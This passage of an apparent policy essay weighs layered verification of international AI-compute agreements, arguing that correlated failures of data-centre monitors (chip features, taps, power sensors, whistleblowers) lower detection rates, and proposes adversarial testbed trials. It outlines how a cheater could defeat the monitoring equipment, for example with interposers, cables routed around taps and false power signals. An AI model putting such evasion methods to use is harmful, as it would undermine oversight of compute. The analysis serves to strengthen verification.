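so together they would catch about 95% of violations. But suppose one trick defeats the chip features, the taps and the sensors at once. The other three would miss a violation 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22%, of the time, and the detection rate would fall to 78%.

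It is easy to imagine a cheater defeating all the monitoring equipment together, because it is all in the same building. Someone who can enter the server hall unseen can attach an interposer to a server, run a cable around a tap and put a false signal into a power meter. The same contractor may have installed all three devices, and their software may come from the same company and use the same code library.

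The layers that rely on people aren't fully independent of the equipment either. A state that orders its engineers to cheat can also threaten potential whistleblowers and coach the people inspectors will interview. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Foreign intelligence depends least on the host's cooperation, but a third country would find its conclusions hard to check, and a government that wanted to end an agreement could invent them.

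Some verification schemes combine several safeguards but fail if any one of them fails. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, needs both special-purpose hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. If each had a 90% chance of working correctly, and they failed independently, the scheme would work only 81% of the time, so the two parts shouldn't count as two separate checks. The report still considers this approach workable, and makes a reasonable case for starting work by arguing that research now would reduce the cost and the security worries of a later agreement.

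Cankaya tries to reduce shared weaknesses in his design. He never relies on a seal or a signing key as the only defence against tampering, and he separates the devices that collect evidence from the machines that evaluate it. An attacker who took over the replay facility still couldn't change the hashes the verifier already held. But several of these protections also depend on physical monitoring, so they would all get weaker if the guards and cameras failed.

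An extra device can also make a data centre less secure, since every tap or control module is another computer that someone might hack. A badly secured device could give a rival a new way in.

Baker and colleagues have the better argument when the violation is large and lasts for months, because a cheater has to hide it every day. Even a check with a 2% chance of detecting the violation on a given day would have an 84% chance of detecting it at least once over 90 days, if the days were independent. But a thief who wants a model's weights may need to succeed only once, so layers are more promising for enforcing a limit on training than for protecting secrets from the other side.

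The claim that the layers are independent still needs testing, and Lucid Computing's testbed could be used for some of that work. Lucid wants to learn which combinations of evidence survive an attack and at what cost. The institute could run a test with a forged attestation report, then repeat it with a false power sensor, with an unmonitored cable, and with two of these failures together. If losing one check made the others much easier to defeat, a verifier could no longer multiply their success rates and would have to look for evidence from outside the building.
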